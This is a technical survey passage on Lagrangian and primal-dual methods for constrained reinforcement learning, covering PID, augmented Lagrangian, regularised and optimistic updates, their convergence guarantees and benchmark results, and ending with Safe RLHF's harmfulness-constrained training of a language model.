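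Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations on DoggoGoal2, but it lowered the return. Results on DoggoButton1 suggest why. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, λ jumped between extremes, so the policy had few rounds to learn steadily from reward. With K_I = 0.001 and proportional control, λ stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high over 40 million steps. The best evidence for the method is that a faster integral controlled cost about as well but earned less reward.

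Fewer runs support the derivative term. It removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. On PointGoal1, where the experimenters raised the limit from 10 to 35 during training, it made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method of safe training, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, the mean cost during training was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 with the ordinary multiplier, but the 99th-percentile episode cost was higher with PID, at 83 compared with 64.

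### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian subtracts a further term that is quadratic in the distance from the limit:

L_σ(π, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (σ/2)(J_C − d)².

The new term and its gradient are both zero at J_C = d, so the term does not move a solution that lies on the limit, but it does change the curvature there. In the example at λ = 1, the plain Lagrangian is 0.4 for every p, while the augmented one is 0.4 − (σ/2)(p − 0.4)², whose only maximum is at p = 0.4. For λ near 1, the best response is p = 0.4 + (1 − λ)/σ, which changes smoothly with λ. This removes the jump at λ = 1 that kept the policy from settling even when the multiplier changed very slowly.

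The argument extends to neural network policies, but only near a solution. At a well-behaved solution, the plain Lagrangian curves downwards along directions that keep the cost at d, since otherwise the policy could gain reward without extra cost. Along the direction that changes the cost, it may be flat or curve upwards. If it curves upwards, gradient ascent on the policy moves away from the solution. The quadratic term adds downward curvature of σ|∇J_C|² in that direction, so a large enough finite σ makes the augmented Lagrangian locally concave in θ (or locally convex, if the problem is written as a minimisation).

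The gradient of the quadratic term is −σ(J_C − d)∇J_C, so the policy moves as if the multiplier were λ + σ(J_C − d). This is proportional control with K = σ. Stooke and colleagues' own equation contains the curvature term σ(J_C − d)∇²J_C, because their λ includes the proportional part, though they count this term as an extra one and a drawback of the quadratic penalty. The two methods are identical in continuous time with an equality constraint. In practice they differ within a training round, because PID keeps λ fixed during PPO's many gradient steps, but the quadratic penalty changes as the policy moves.

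### APPO

The formula above would also penalise a policy for being far below the limit, which the constraint allows. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore subtract

(σ/2) [max(0, λ/σ + J_C − d)² − λ²/σ²]

from the reward objective. Above d − λ/σ this equals the two penalty terms of L_σ, and below it the penalty is constant. At λ = 1 and σ = 5 in the example, the penalty acts on any p above 0.2, so it slows the policy before a violation.

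Dai and colleagues' algorithm, APPO, estimates reward and cost with PPO's clipped objectives. It updates λ by adding σ(J_C − d) and multiplies σ by a fixed factor whenever the violation exceeds 1/σ. They prove that above some finite σ, the augmented problem has the same feasible optimal policies as the constrained one. A quadratic penalty without a multiplier has no such threshold. In the example, it would settle at p = 0.4 + 1/σ, which is above the limit for every finite σ.

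APPO's average cost met the limit on all eight tasks tested, which came from three benchmarks. Among the algorithms that met the limit, APPO had the highest return on six tasks, tied on one and trailed PID by 0.6 on the other, where returns were nearly 5,000. The multiplier methods differ most clearly on the four navigation tasks, which all have a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

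| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 16.2, 22.2 | 11.3, 24.8 | 23.6, 24.3 |
| Car Goal | 28.1, 20.2 | 15.5, 24.2 | 28.1, 18.5 |
| Point Button | 6.6, 17.8 | 2.3, 20.1 | 8.6, 20.4 |
| Car Button | 1.8, 23.9 | 1.0, 20.7 | 2.2, 23.9 |

PID had a lower return than the ordinary multiplier on all four. Dai and colleagues say that its three gains take a long time to tune, so the lower return may reflect the settings they found. The results also do little to support their claim of precise cost control. On Car Button, the 95% confidence interval for APPO's cost is 23.9 ± 52.3, and its return of 2.2 ± 2.4 is not clearly different from the ordinary multiplier's 1.8 ± 2.6.

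### PPO-EAL

A more recent algorithm, which Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, designed for robots with several physical limits, applies the quadratic penalty only above the limit:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (β/2) max(0, J_C − d)².

Here β is a fixed penalty coefficient, unrelated to the gradient ratio above. This form is simpler than APPO's, but it adds no curvature below the limit, so in the example at λ = 1, every p from 0 to 0.4 gives the same value. The paper's exactness theorem states that a feasible stationary point is a local solution of the constrained problem when λ is near its best value and β is large. The policy p = 0.2 meets those conditions but earns half the best reward, so the theorem needs a further condition to rule out unused slack. The experiments also set β to the multiplier's learning rate, not to a value the theorem shows is sufficient. Ding, Gao and colleagues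 describe this setting as a mild regulariser.

A variant, PPO-EAL-m, adds k_d times the latest change in cost to each multiplier update. Unless λ hits zero, this acts as a proportional term, because the changes sum over rounds to the current cost minus the initial cost, although it was introduced as momentum, or a derivative-type correction.

In simulation, the cost was the fraction of time that a robot exceeded a physical limit. On a walking task for a four-legged robot, with separate limits for joint position, velocity and torque, PPO-EAL-m and PPO-Lagrangian both met all three limits, with rewards of 27.59 and 27.07 respectively. The PPO-EAL-m figures come from one random seed. Across five seeds, it clearly met every limit on two, narrowly missed one limit on another, and failed on the other two. Without the correction, only one seed clearly passed. PPO-EAL without the correction still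 violated at least one limit when the penalty coefficient was raised to 50 and 100 times its default.

Ding, Gao and colleagues also ran a gear-assembly policy on a real robot arm. PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% of 20 trials and unconstrained PPO in 30%. In successful trials, mean peak contact force fell from 53.4 newtons with PPO to 28.7 with PPO-EAL and 21.5 with the correction. This is useful evidence that training with a force constraint carries over to hardware, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the quadratic term, because they ran no other constrained method on the arm.

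### Active disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies another method from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats all unmodeled effects as a single disturbance, estimates it from recent measurements, and offsets it. The paper's model assumes that the cost's acceleration over training equals an unknown disturbance minus λ.

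They also replace the fixed limit with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and approaches d smoothly. If training starts at a steady cost of 75 with a limit of 25, and their tightening rate is 0.1, the target is about 62 after 10 rounds and 27 after 50. The resulting rule is

λ = (a + ωb)(J_C − r) + (b + ω)(J_C′ − r′) + ωa ∫(J_C − r) − r″,

where a and b are gains, ω controls how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts, and primes are again rates of change. Once r has reached d, this is an ordinary PID rule with a particular choice of gains. What ADRC adds in practice is the moving target and an automatic choice of ω.

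On RacecarGoal with PPO and a limit of 25, the cost was above the limit for 81% of training with the ordinary multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. The average costs were 54, 49 and 30, all above the limit. With TD3, an algorithm that reuses old data, the violation rates on the same task were much closer, at 75%, 73% and 71%. In a separate ablation with PPO, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the adaptive ω instead raised it to 54%, so both additions seem to matter.

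It is unclear how much better ADRC is than a well-tuned PID controller, because Zhang and colleagues ran PID only at OmniSafe's default gains for PPO and TRPO. ADRC also needs tuning, although they claim it removes trial and error. On RacecarGoal, raising its parameter *a* from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

### Noisy costs and unsafe intermediate policies

All these rules respond more directly to measured cost than the ordinary update does, so they also pass on more of its noise. A derivative term is especially sensitive to noise because the difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single one. The PID rule's derivative term counts only increases in cost, so noise pushes λ up on average. Zhang and colleagues choose ω using third differences of the cost, which have a standard deviation about 4.5 times that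 of a single measurement.

Smoothing reduces the noise but brings back some of the delay. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional term with a running average that keeps 95% of its previous value each round, and they measure the rise in cost over 15 rounds. In the two-action example at η = 0.1, the same 95% smoothing raises the gain needed for damping from 0.1 to about 0.57. The user has to choose the smoothing along with the gains, and a good setting for one task may not suit another. A steady λ also does not ensure a good policy. In one tabular test, PID was stable but far from optimal.

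None of these methods guarantees that every policy during training is feasible. APPO's theorem describes the solutions of the augmented problem, not the policies produced before them, and PPO-EAL's convergence result applies in the limit of infinitely many updates. Zhang and colleagues bound the average violation in their simplified model of training and explicitly make no claim about the safety of individual episodes. In the two-action example, the first 12 policies all exceed the limit in a well-damped run with η = 0.1 and K = 1, starting at p = 0.5 and I = 1.

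## NPG-PD and what is proved for its average and final policies

The multiplier rules described so far either have guarantees that hold only after infinitely many updates or have no guarantee for the policies a run actually produces. Ding and colleagues introduced the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) in 2020 and strengthened its analysis in 2022. NPG-PD has an error bound after any finite number of updates, but the bound applies to the average over all the policies in a run. That average can be nearly perfect while almost every individual policy is far from the solution. Later methods change the updates so that the final policy converges too.

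### The algorithm

Each round of NPG-PD takes one step on the policy and one on the multiplier:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η₁ F⁺ ∇L(π_t, λ_t)

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η₂ (J_C(π_t) − d), clipped to lie between 0 and 2/((1−γ)ξ).

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π ∇log πᵀ over the states and actions the policy visits. It measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each parameter. Multiplying the gradient by the pseudo-inverse F⁺ gives a step whose length reflects how much the policy's behaviour changes. The slack ξ comes from the Slater condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the cap on λ is at least twice the optimal multiplier.

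If the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, the matrix drops out and the policy step becomes

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) · exp(η₁ (A_R − λ_t A_C) / (1−γ)),

where A_R and A_C are the exact reward and cost advantages. The two-action example has one-step episodes, so γ is 0. With the step size that Ding and colleagues prescribe, η₁ = 2 log 2, each update multiplies the odds of "fast" by 4^(1−λ). The odds quadruple when λ = 0, stay the same when λ = 1 and fall to a quarter when λ = 2.

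### The bound and its proof

Ding and colleagues prove that, for T updates with η₂ = 2(1−γ)/√T, the average reward of the T policies is within 7/((1−γ)²√T) of the best feasible reward. They also prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1−γ)²√T). Neither bound depends on the number of states, and both apply to the global optimum even though J_R is not concave in the parameters.

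Ding and colleagues prove a much weaker result for PG-PD, the version that uses an ordinary gradient step. The rate is 1/T^(1/4), with a constant that grows with the number of states and actions. The theorem also requires a starting policy whose reward is at least as high as that of the best feasible policy.

The convergence rate of NPG-PD is more informative than the bound's numerical values, because the constants in the bound are large for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, no policy can have a return above 100, but the bound on the reward gap stays above 100 until T reaches 490,000.

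The proof tracks the KL divergence from the optimal policy π* to the current policy π_t, averaged over the states that π* visits. Because each update multiplies action probabilities by an exponential of the penalised advantage, the divergence tends to fall when π* does better than π_t on the current Lagrangian. It starts at no more than log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and it cannot go below zero. This limits the total amount by which π* can beat the policies in the run:

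average over t of [J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t) + λ_t (J_C(π_t) − J_C(π*))] ≤ log|A|/(η₁T) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1−γ)³.

The last term is the price of changing λ while the policy is still learning.

The next step removes the penalty from the left-hand side. λ² starts at zero and ends at zero or above, and each update raises it by at most 2η₂λ_t(J_C(π_t) − d) plus a small term of order η₂². The average of λ_t(J_C(π_t) − d) therefore cannot be far below zero, so the penalty cannot offset a large reward gap.

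Bounding the violation takes one more argument, because policies above the limit may earn more than π* and make the reward gap negative. Comparing λ_t with its cap shows that the average reward gap plus the cap times any average excess cost is small. Strong duality limits the extra reward to λ* per unit of excess cost. Since the cap is at least twice λ*, the extra reward can offset at most half of the cap times the excess cost, so the excess must be small. Some error terms grow with η₂ and others with 1/(η₂T), and choosing η₂ proportional to 1/√T balances them.

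Each of these arguments bounds a sum over the run, so it guarantees little about any one policy. Ding and colleagues prove that each policy update does not reduce the Lagrangian at the current λ. But an update can still reduce either reward or safety, because the guarantee covers only their weighted combination.

### What the average hides

The sequence that alternates between p = 0.8 and p = 0 meets both bounds with zero error although half its policies are infeasible, and NPG-PD can do worse. In the example with T = 1,000, starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0, the policy quickly reaches p ≈ 1 while λ rises. After 28 updates λ passes 1, but by then the odds of "fast" are so high that they take about another 28 updates to come down. λ reaches about 2 before p drops, and p then stays near 0 for about 80 updates while λ falls toward 0.

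The cycle then repeats. About 40% of the policies are near p = 1, nearly all the rest are near p = 0, and hardly any are close to p = 0.4. The average cost over the run exceeds the limit by at most about 0.03, which is consistent with the theorem.

Lu and colleagues ran almost the same experiment. Their two-armed bandit has the same rewards and, once translated, the same costs, with a limit of 0.3. They ran 1,000 updates with the theorem's step sizes, and the policies kept oscillating.

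In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the difference with soft and hard violation, which correspond to weak and strong regret. In the run above, with one episode per policy, the soft violation is at most about 32, but the hard violation is about 240.

#### Mixture policies

A user can achieve the average guarantee by running a mixture policy, which draws one of the T stored policies at random for each episode. Its expected reward and cost equal the averages in the theorem.

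In the example, a mixture redrawn for every episode is indistinguishable from a policy with the same average p, because both choose "fast" equally often. But if a manufacturer draws one stored policy for each robot and leaves it installed, about 40% of the robots will choose "fast" almost every time. Lu and colleagues raise this objection for safety-critical uses, since the guarantee holds only in expectation over the draw. They also point out that storing every intermediate policy takes a lot of memory.

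A single policy has the same reward and cost as the stored policies do on average, and the proof of the violation bound relies on it. In each state, this policy averages the stored policies' action probabilities, weighted by how often each one visits that state. With one state, this is the average of p, which is easy to compute. For a robot with continuous states, computing it would require the visiting frequencies of every stored policy, and averaging the networks' parameters does not give the same result.

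#### Tightening the limit

Ding and colleagues also show how to remove the remaining average violation by training against a stricter limit, d − δ, with δ of the same order as the target error ε. After on the order of 1/ε² updates, the average cost is at or below the original limit and the average reward is still within order ε of the best. The target error must be less than half the slack ξ, since the stricter limit might otherwise leave too little slack.

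In the example, tightening the limit from 0.4 to 0.35 lowers the reward by 0.05. But it only makes the policy visit p ≈ 1 less often, about 35% of the time. The peaks are as high as before, so no positive limit would make every policy in that run feasible.

### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

The swings persist because the plain Lagrangian is flat in p at λ = 1, so nothing holds the policy at 0.4. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add curvature in both variables. Their regularised method, RPG-PD, works with

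L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ (H(π) + λ²/2),

where H is the discounted entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The policy maximises this expression and the multiplier minimises it, so the entropy term favours randomness and the quadratic term favours a small λ. The multiplier step becomes

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ) λ_t + η (J_C(π_t) − d),

again clipped to an interval. The policy step is the exponential update with an added bonus of −τ log π(a|s) for each action. Both steps use the same constant η, so λ no longer has to move more slowly than the policy.

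In the example, the best response to a fixed λ is now

p = sigmoid((1 − λ)/τ), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

With the entropy term, p falls smoothly as λ increases, instead of jumping from 1 to 0, and exactly one multiplier, λ = 1 + 0.405τ, selects p = 0.4. A fixed weight on the cost can therefore pick out the right policy, which no fixed weight could do without the entropy term.

The quadratic term on λ makes the final cost exceed the limit by τλ, because λ = (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d) at the point where both updates stop. With τ = 0.08, the example settles at p ≈ 0.48 instead of 0.4. To end at 0.4, the designer would have to train with a limit of about 0.317. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable tightening exists in general. In this example, it makes the final policy feasible, which is more useful than a feasible average.

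With τ = 0.08 and η = 0.1, the swings near the solution halve about every 100 updates. Without regularisation, they slowly grow. A larger τ damps them faster but leaves the final policy further from the true optimum.

This trade-off determines the convergence rate. Ding and colleagues prove that the distance to the regularised solution shrinks by a factor of e^(−ητ) per update, down to a floor proportional to η/τ. To bring the reward gap and the violation below ε, they set τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴. This makes ητ of order ε⁶, so the method needs about 1/ε⁶ updates, up to logarithmic factors, after which every policy keeps both the reward gap and the violation below ε.

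### Optimistic steps

The second method in the 2023 paper, OPG-PD, damps the oscillations without changing the problem. It first takes a trial step with the previous gradient, then computes the gradient at the trial point and uses it for the real step. Researchers call such steps optimistic because the method uses the previous gradient as a prediction of the next one.

Away from the bounds, this is equivalent to moving along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier, that means

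λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η [2(J_C(π_t) − d) − (J_C(π_{t−1}) − d)],

which adds a proportional term with gain η, as in a PID rule. The policy gets the same kind of correction. In the example with gradient steps taken directly on p and λ at η = 0.1, the plain updates increase the swings by about 0.5% per step. The correction to λ roughly cancels that growth, and the correction to p makes the swings shrink by about 0.5% per step, so they halve every 137 steps or so.

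Ding and colleagues prove that OPG-PD's distance to the set of solutions shrinks toward zero by a constant factor per update. In theory, this is much faster than RPG-PD's rate. The theorem assumes that all optimal policies have the same state visitation frequencies and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The factor depends on the problem and may be extremely close to 1.

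The permitted step size is also tiny, at most (1−γ)³/(4|A|), which is 0.000125 for two actions at γ = 0.9. The experiment in the same paper used a step size of 0.1, which would satisfy this condition only for a discount factor below about 0.07. Its good result is evidence for the method but does not illustrate the theorem.

ReLOAD (Moskovitz et al., 2023) also uses optimistic updates, with a policy step based on multiplicative weights. Lu and colleagues list it as having a guarantee for the last iterate but no stated convergence rate.

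### Dual descent

Dual descent nearly solves the penalised problem before each change to λ, which avoids the interaction between a moving policy and a moving λ. This is not enough on the plain Lagrangian, because the solution in the example jumps at λ = 1. Lu and colleagues, following earlier work by Ying and colleagues (2022), therefore add an entropy bonus of weight τ. Each λ then has one best policy, and the dual function becomes smooth, with slope d − J_C at that policy.

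Their algorithm has three parts:

1. Starting from the last policy, take K natural gradient steps on the entropy-regularised problem for the current λ.
2. Measure the cost and move λ by β(J_C − d), after shrinking it slightly as in RPG-PD.
3. When λ has converged, solve the penalised problem once more for the final λ and return that policy.

The "last iterate" in their theorems is the policy from step 3. A user can deploy this single policy, but it is not simply the one the alternating updates ended with.

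If K is large enough to solve each problem accurately, about 1/ε² gradient evaluations are enough. With K = 1, the algorithm is an ordinary primal-dual method that takes one policy step for each multiplier step. Lu and colleagues show that this still works if λ changes slowly. The best policy for the new λ is then close to the best policy for the old one, so a single step from the current policy can stay close to it. Their first analysis of this case gives about 1/ε⁵ gradient evaluations.

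The rate improves if the algorithm solves the first penalised problem accurately before changing λ. The policy then begins close to its target, where the error after a step is proportional to the square of the error before it. The total becomes 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), up to logarithms. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, so adding a second policy step lowers the exponent by half as much as adding many steps would.

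In the two-action example, one policy step gives p = sigmoid((1 − λ)/τ) exactly, because the value of each action does not depend on the policy. With τ and β both at 0.01, the error in λ falls by about a quarter with each update near the solution. This explains why the method converged on Lu and colleagues' bandit while NPG-PD oscillated. Because one step already solves the inner problem, that bandit is a poor test of whether one step can track the solution as λ changes. Lu and colleagues also shrank λ with a weight of 0.01, so the policy should settle about 0.01 above the limit, and the violation they describe as zero is probably small but not zero.

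### Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues designed state augmentation for a λ that keeps changing. The designer trains one policy, which takes the state and λ as inputs, on the penalised reward for many values of λ. During deployment, the agent continues to update λ from the costs it incurs and uses the current value to choose its actions.

In the example, the trained policy is "fast" when λ is below 1 and "slow" otherwise. Starting from λ = 1 with η = 0.1, each "fast" episode raises λ by 0.06 and each "slow" one lowers it by 0.04. The agent repeats the pattern slow, fast, slow, fast, slow, so it chooses "fast" in two of every five episodes. Its accumulated cost never exceeds the allowance by more than 0.4.

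This controls the running total more tightly than random choice with p = 0.4, whose total drifts further from the allowance as episodes accumulate. It also needs no stored policies. But the agent has to measure cost while in use, which may be impossible when only a simulator or a human assessor can detect what the cost represents. The guarantee is also still about averages over time.

### Tests on small problems

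The 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues compares four methods on one small tabular problem, with a step size of 0.1 for each and τ = 0.08 for RPG-PD. It presents the results as learning curves:

- **NPG-PD** oscillated, and its final policy violated the constraint.
- **RPG-PD** oscillated at first and then settled, with slightly less reward than the best method.
- **OPG-PD** hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward.
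- **PID** hardly oscillated either, but its reward was far below the best.

RPG-PD and OPG-PD both met the constraint at the end. For RPG-PD this is a little surprising, because a fully converged run with a positive multiplier λ should exceed the cost limit by τλ. Perhaps λ was close to zero, or the excess was too small to see.

The comparison clearly supports damping over plain NPG-PD, but it is weaker evidence against PID, because we can infer little about how well a tuned controller would perform from results at a shared step size.

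Lu and colleagues compared their method with alternatives including RPG-PD, ReLOAD and an accelerated form of dual descent on two larger tabular problems. In one, the agent had to reach a goal on a 21-state grid without falling into a chasm. The other was a descent through 25 states with two landmines. They tuned each method separately, keeping the setting with the smallest reward gap among those that ended no more than 0.001 over the limit. Their method, with K = 1 and 50 warm-up steps, converged fastest and without oscillating.

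They searched 75 settings for RPG-PD and only four for their own method, so extra tuning does not explain the result. But in both problems the agent started in a uniformly random state, so every state was a possible start. Their theory does not require this condition, and the experiments do not show how the methods compare when it fails.

### How the rates compare

Most last-iterate theorems assume coverage, meaning that every state has a nonzero probability of being the starting state. A robot that always starts in the same pose violates this assumption. The table gives the number of policy gradient evaluations needed to bring the reward gap and violation to at most ε. Most of the counts are taken from Lu and colleagues' list, and all omit logarithmic factors. The column for ε = 0.1 also omits constants. The first row is for averages, and the others are for a single policy.

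| Method | Evaluations | At ε = 0.1 | Coverage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, average only | 1/ε² | 100 | Not needed | Mixture policy needed for deployment |
| Accelerated dual descent (2022) | 1/ε² | 100 | Needed | Accurate inner solution |
| OPG-PD | ln(1/ε) | 2.3 | Needed | Constants may be unbounded |
| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 | Disputed | Minimum probability for every action |
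| Müller and colleagues' method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion | Not needed | Episodes of fixed length |
| ReLOAD | Not stated | – | Not needed | – |
| Lu and colleagues' dual descent | 1/ε² | 100 | Not needed | Accurate inner solution |
| The same with K = 1 | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | Not needed | Slow multiplier |
| The same with K = 1 and a warm start | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,162 | Not needed | Accurate first policy |

The entry for RPG-PD is disputed. Lu and colleagues mark it as needing coverage, but the 2023 paper says explicitly that it does not require an exploratory starting distribution. The paper's main theorem is stated without that assumption, which favours the paper's account.

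The exponents measure how quickly the work grows as ε shrinks. Halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by 4 when the exponent is 2, by about 11 when it is 3.5, and by 64 when it is 6. But the exponents are a poor guide to the actual number of updates, which also depends on constants. For NPG-PD the constants are known, and at γ = 0.9 the reward bound falls to 0.1 only after 49 million updates, whereas the exponent alone would give 100. OPG-PD's exponent of 2.3 is even less informative because its hidden constant has no known general bound.

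All the rows in the table assume that the algorithm can evaluate every policy exactly. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate values from episodes and explore states it has rarely seen. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) analyse this harder setting in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm combines RPG-PD's regularised updates with value estimates that are deliberately too high where data are scarce, which encourages exploration. This technique is called optimism, but it is unrelated to the optimistic gradient steps in OPG-PD.

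For problems with a finite table of states, Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes needed from about 1/ε¹⁴, which they attribute to Müller and colleagues' analysis, to about 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the number falls from 100 trillion to one million. This result isn't directly comparable with the 3,162 in the table, because one exact gradient evaluation may require a great many episodes. For example, NPG-PD's average guarantee takes 1/ε² updates with exact values, but Ding and colleagues need 1/ε⁴ sampled trajectories when the algorithm has to estimate those values.

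### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The tabular theorems assume the policy can be set freely in each state. A neural network shares parameters between states, so improving its behaviour in one can make it worse in another. With such a policy, the Lagrangian may have a duality gap, and the exponential update becomes an approximation. Ding and colleagues (2022) recover the 1/√T rate for general smooth policies, but only up to an error that depends on how closely the policy class can follow the ideal update. More training does not remove this error. Their 2020 analysis had a slower rate in this setting.

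The strongest last-iterate results beyond tabular policies are for log-linear policies, which apply a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. These are much simpler than neural networks, which learn their features, but the results still require a very small approximation error. To reach an error of ε, Lu and colleagues need the features to represent the action values to within order ε⁴ for every state and action, or 0.0001 at ε = 0.1. RPG-PD's condition of ε⁸ applies to an average squared error, so the typical error it allows may also be about ε⁴.

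Some theorems for general policies instead assume that the Fisher matrix is never close to singular, which means that moving the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the policy. According to Lu and colleagues, this assumption fails even for log-linear policies. It also seems unlikely to hold for large networks, since many of their parameters can change with little effect on behaviour.

Lu and colleagues extend the argument about keeping up with λ to imperfect value estimates, but the policy's distance from its target then has a floor proportional to the estimation error divided by τ. A smaller τ reduces the bias from the entropy bonus but raises this floor. In a typical PPO run, the value networks change along with the policy, and nobody knows the largest error over all states.

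Exploration can also make the policy that collects the data less safe than the one the algorithm returns. Zhou and colleagues analyse this in problems where the agent has to learn the features that describe the transitions. Their bound on the total soft violation over K rounds grows like √K for the returned policies, and like K^(3/4) when random exploratory actions are included. At K = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 and 1,000.

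A second algorithm in the same paper bounds hard violation instead, so cautious rounds cannot cancel dangerous ones. The total hard violation grows like √K for the returned policies and K^(7/8) with exploration included. In both cases the average excess per round goes to zero, which rules out permanent swings like those of NPG-PD. Zhou and colleagues stress that this still does not make each training episode safe. Their bounds also exclude the steps the agent takes to reach the states it samples.

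## Safe RLHF and the harmfulness limit on a language model

Researchers have applied learned multipliers to large language models, although none of the exact tabular theorems covers them. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did so in *Safe RLHF* to make a chat model helpful while limiting how harmful its answers are. They describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

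In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO trains the language model to score well on it. An episode is one response, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the score comes with the last token. Training also subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to β times the language model's KL divergence from the starting model, called the reference model. This keeps the language model from drifting into text that scores well but reads badly.

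### Separate labels for help and harm

With a single preference label, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank responses separately on each criterion. Annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. Separate rankings modestly improved agreement between annotators, from 61.65% for a single overall ranking to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

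The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels, by minimising

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − Σ log σ(s · C),

where σ is the sigmoid function, the sum covers both responses, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Rankings alone would fix only differences in cost, so a limit on its level would mean nothing. The second term makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. If the model fits the labels well, σ(C) is roughly the probability that a response is harmful, which is 5% at a cost of −3 and 99% at a cost of 5.

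On test data, the first cost model classified 95.62% of responses correctly, and the cost models for the two later rounds classified about 85% correctly. All three ranked about 75% of pairs correctly.

### The limit and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses instead. In this report's notation, the constraint is J_C ≤ d, with d = 0 in the first training round and d = −3 in the next two.

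The policy step is that of PPO-Lagrangian, including the division by 1 + λ. The multiplier step is different:

λ_{k+1} = λ_k · exp(α λ_k (J_C − d)),

where α is the learning rate and a moving average of recent costs estimates J_C. This keeps λ positive without clipping, but it also makes the speed of the response depend on λ itself. With the first round's settings, α = 0.01 and λ = 1, an excess cost of 6 raises λ by about 6% in one update. If λ has already fallen to 0.1, the same excess raises it by only 0.6%, so the penalty returns slowly after a long safe period. Growth also accelerates while a violation lasts. With the excess fixed at 6, λ takes nine updates to double from 1 and only nine more to pass 45.

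Because costs can be negative, a policy can be strictly below a limit of zero. The Slater condition can therefore hold at that limit, and λ can fall as well as rise.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The starting model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-answer pairs. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected and labelled new responses, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tried to elicit harmful answers from the current model and added the prompts that succeeded. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

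On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins, was higher than Alpaca-7B's by 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, Beaver-v3 would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

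This is good evidence that the whole procedure worked on a small 2023 model, but it doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed, because the rounds also added new prompts and labels. It also provides little evidence about models that already refuse most harmful requests, because Alpaca-7B answered about half of these prompts harmfully. Training covered only single-turn conversations.

A more direct test of the multiplier compared Safe RLHF with training on R − νC for seven fixed weights ν between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4's comparisons, weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues attribute Safe RLHF's advantage to the continual adjustment of λ, but the KL penalty is a reason to doubt this explanation.

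### Computing the multiplier before training

Without a KL penalty, no fixed multiplier in the two-action example singles out p = 0.4. The penalty breaks the tie, much as an entropy bonus does, and gives each λ exactly one best policy:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R − λC)/β),

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref the reference model. Suppose the reference policy chooses "fast" 90% of the time and β = 0.1. The odds of "fast" are then 9 · exp((1 − λ)/0.1), and λ = 1.26 gives exactly p = 0.4.

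If training reaches the best policy, the right fixed weight should therefore do as well as an adaptive one. Safe RLHF's advantage over fixed weights of 1 and 2 may come from the coarse choice of weights. It may also come from a difference in the strength of the KL penalty, because Safe RLHF divides its score by 1 + λ and the fixed-weight method does not.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the formula to find λ before training. Substituting π_λ into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

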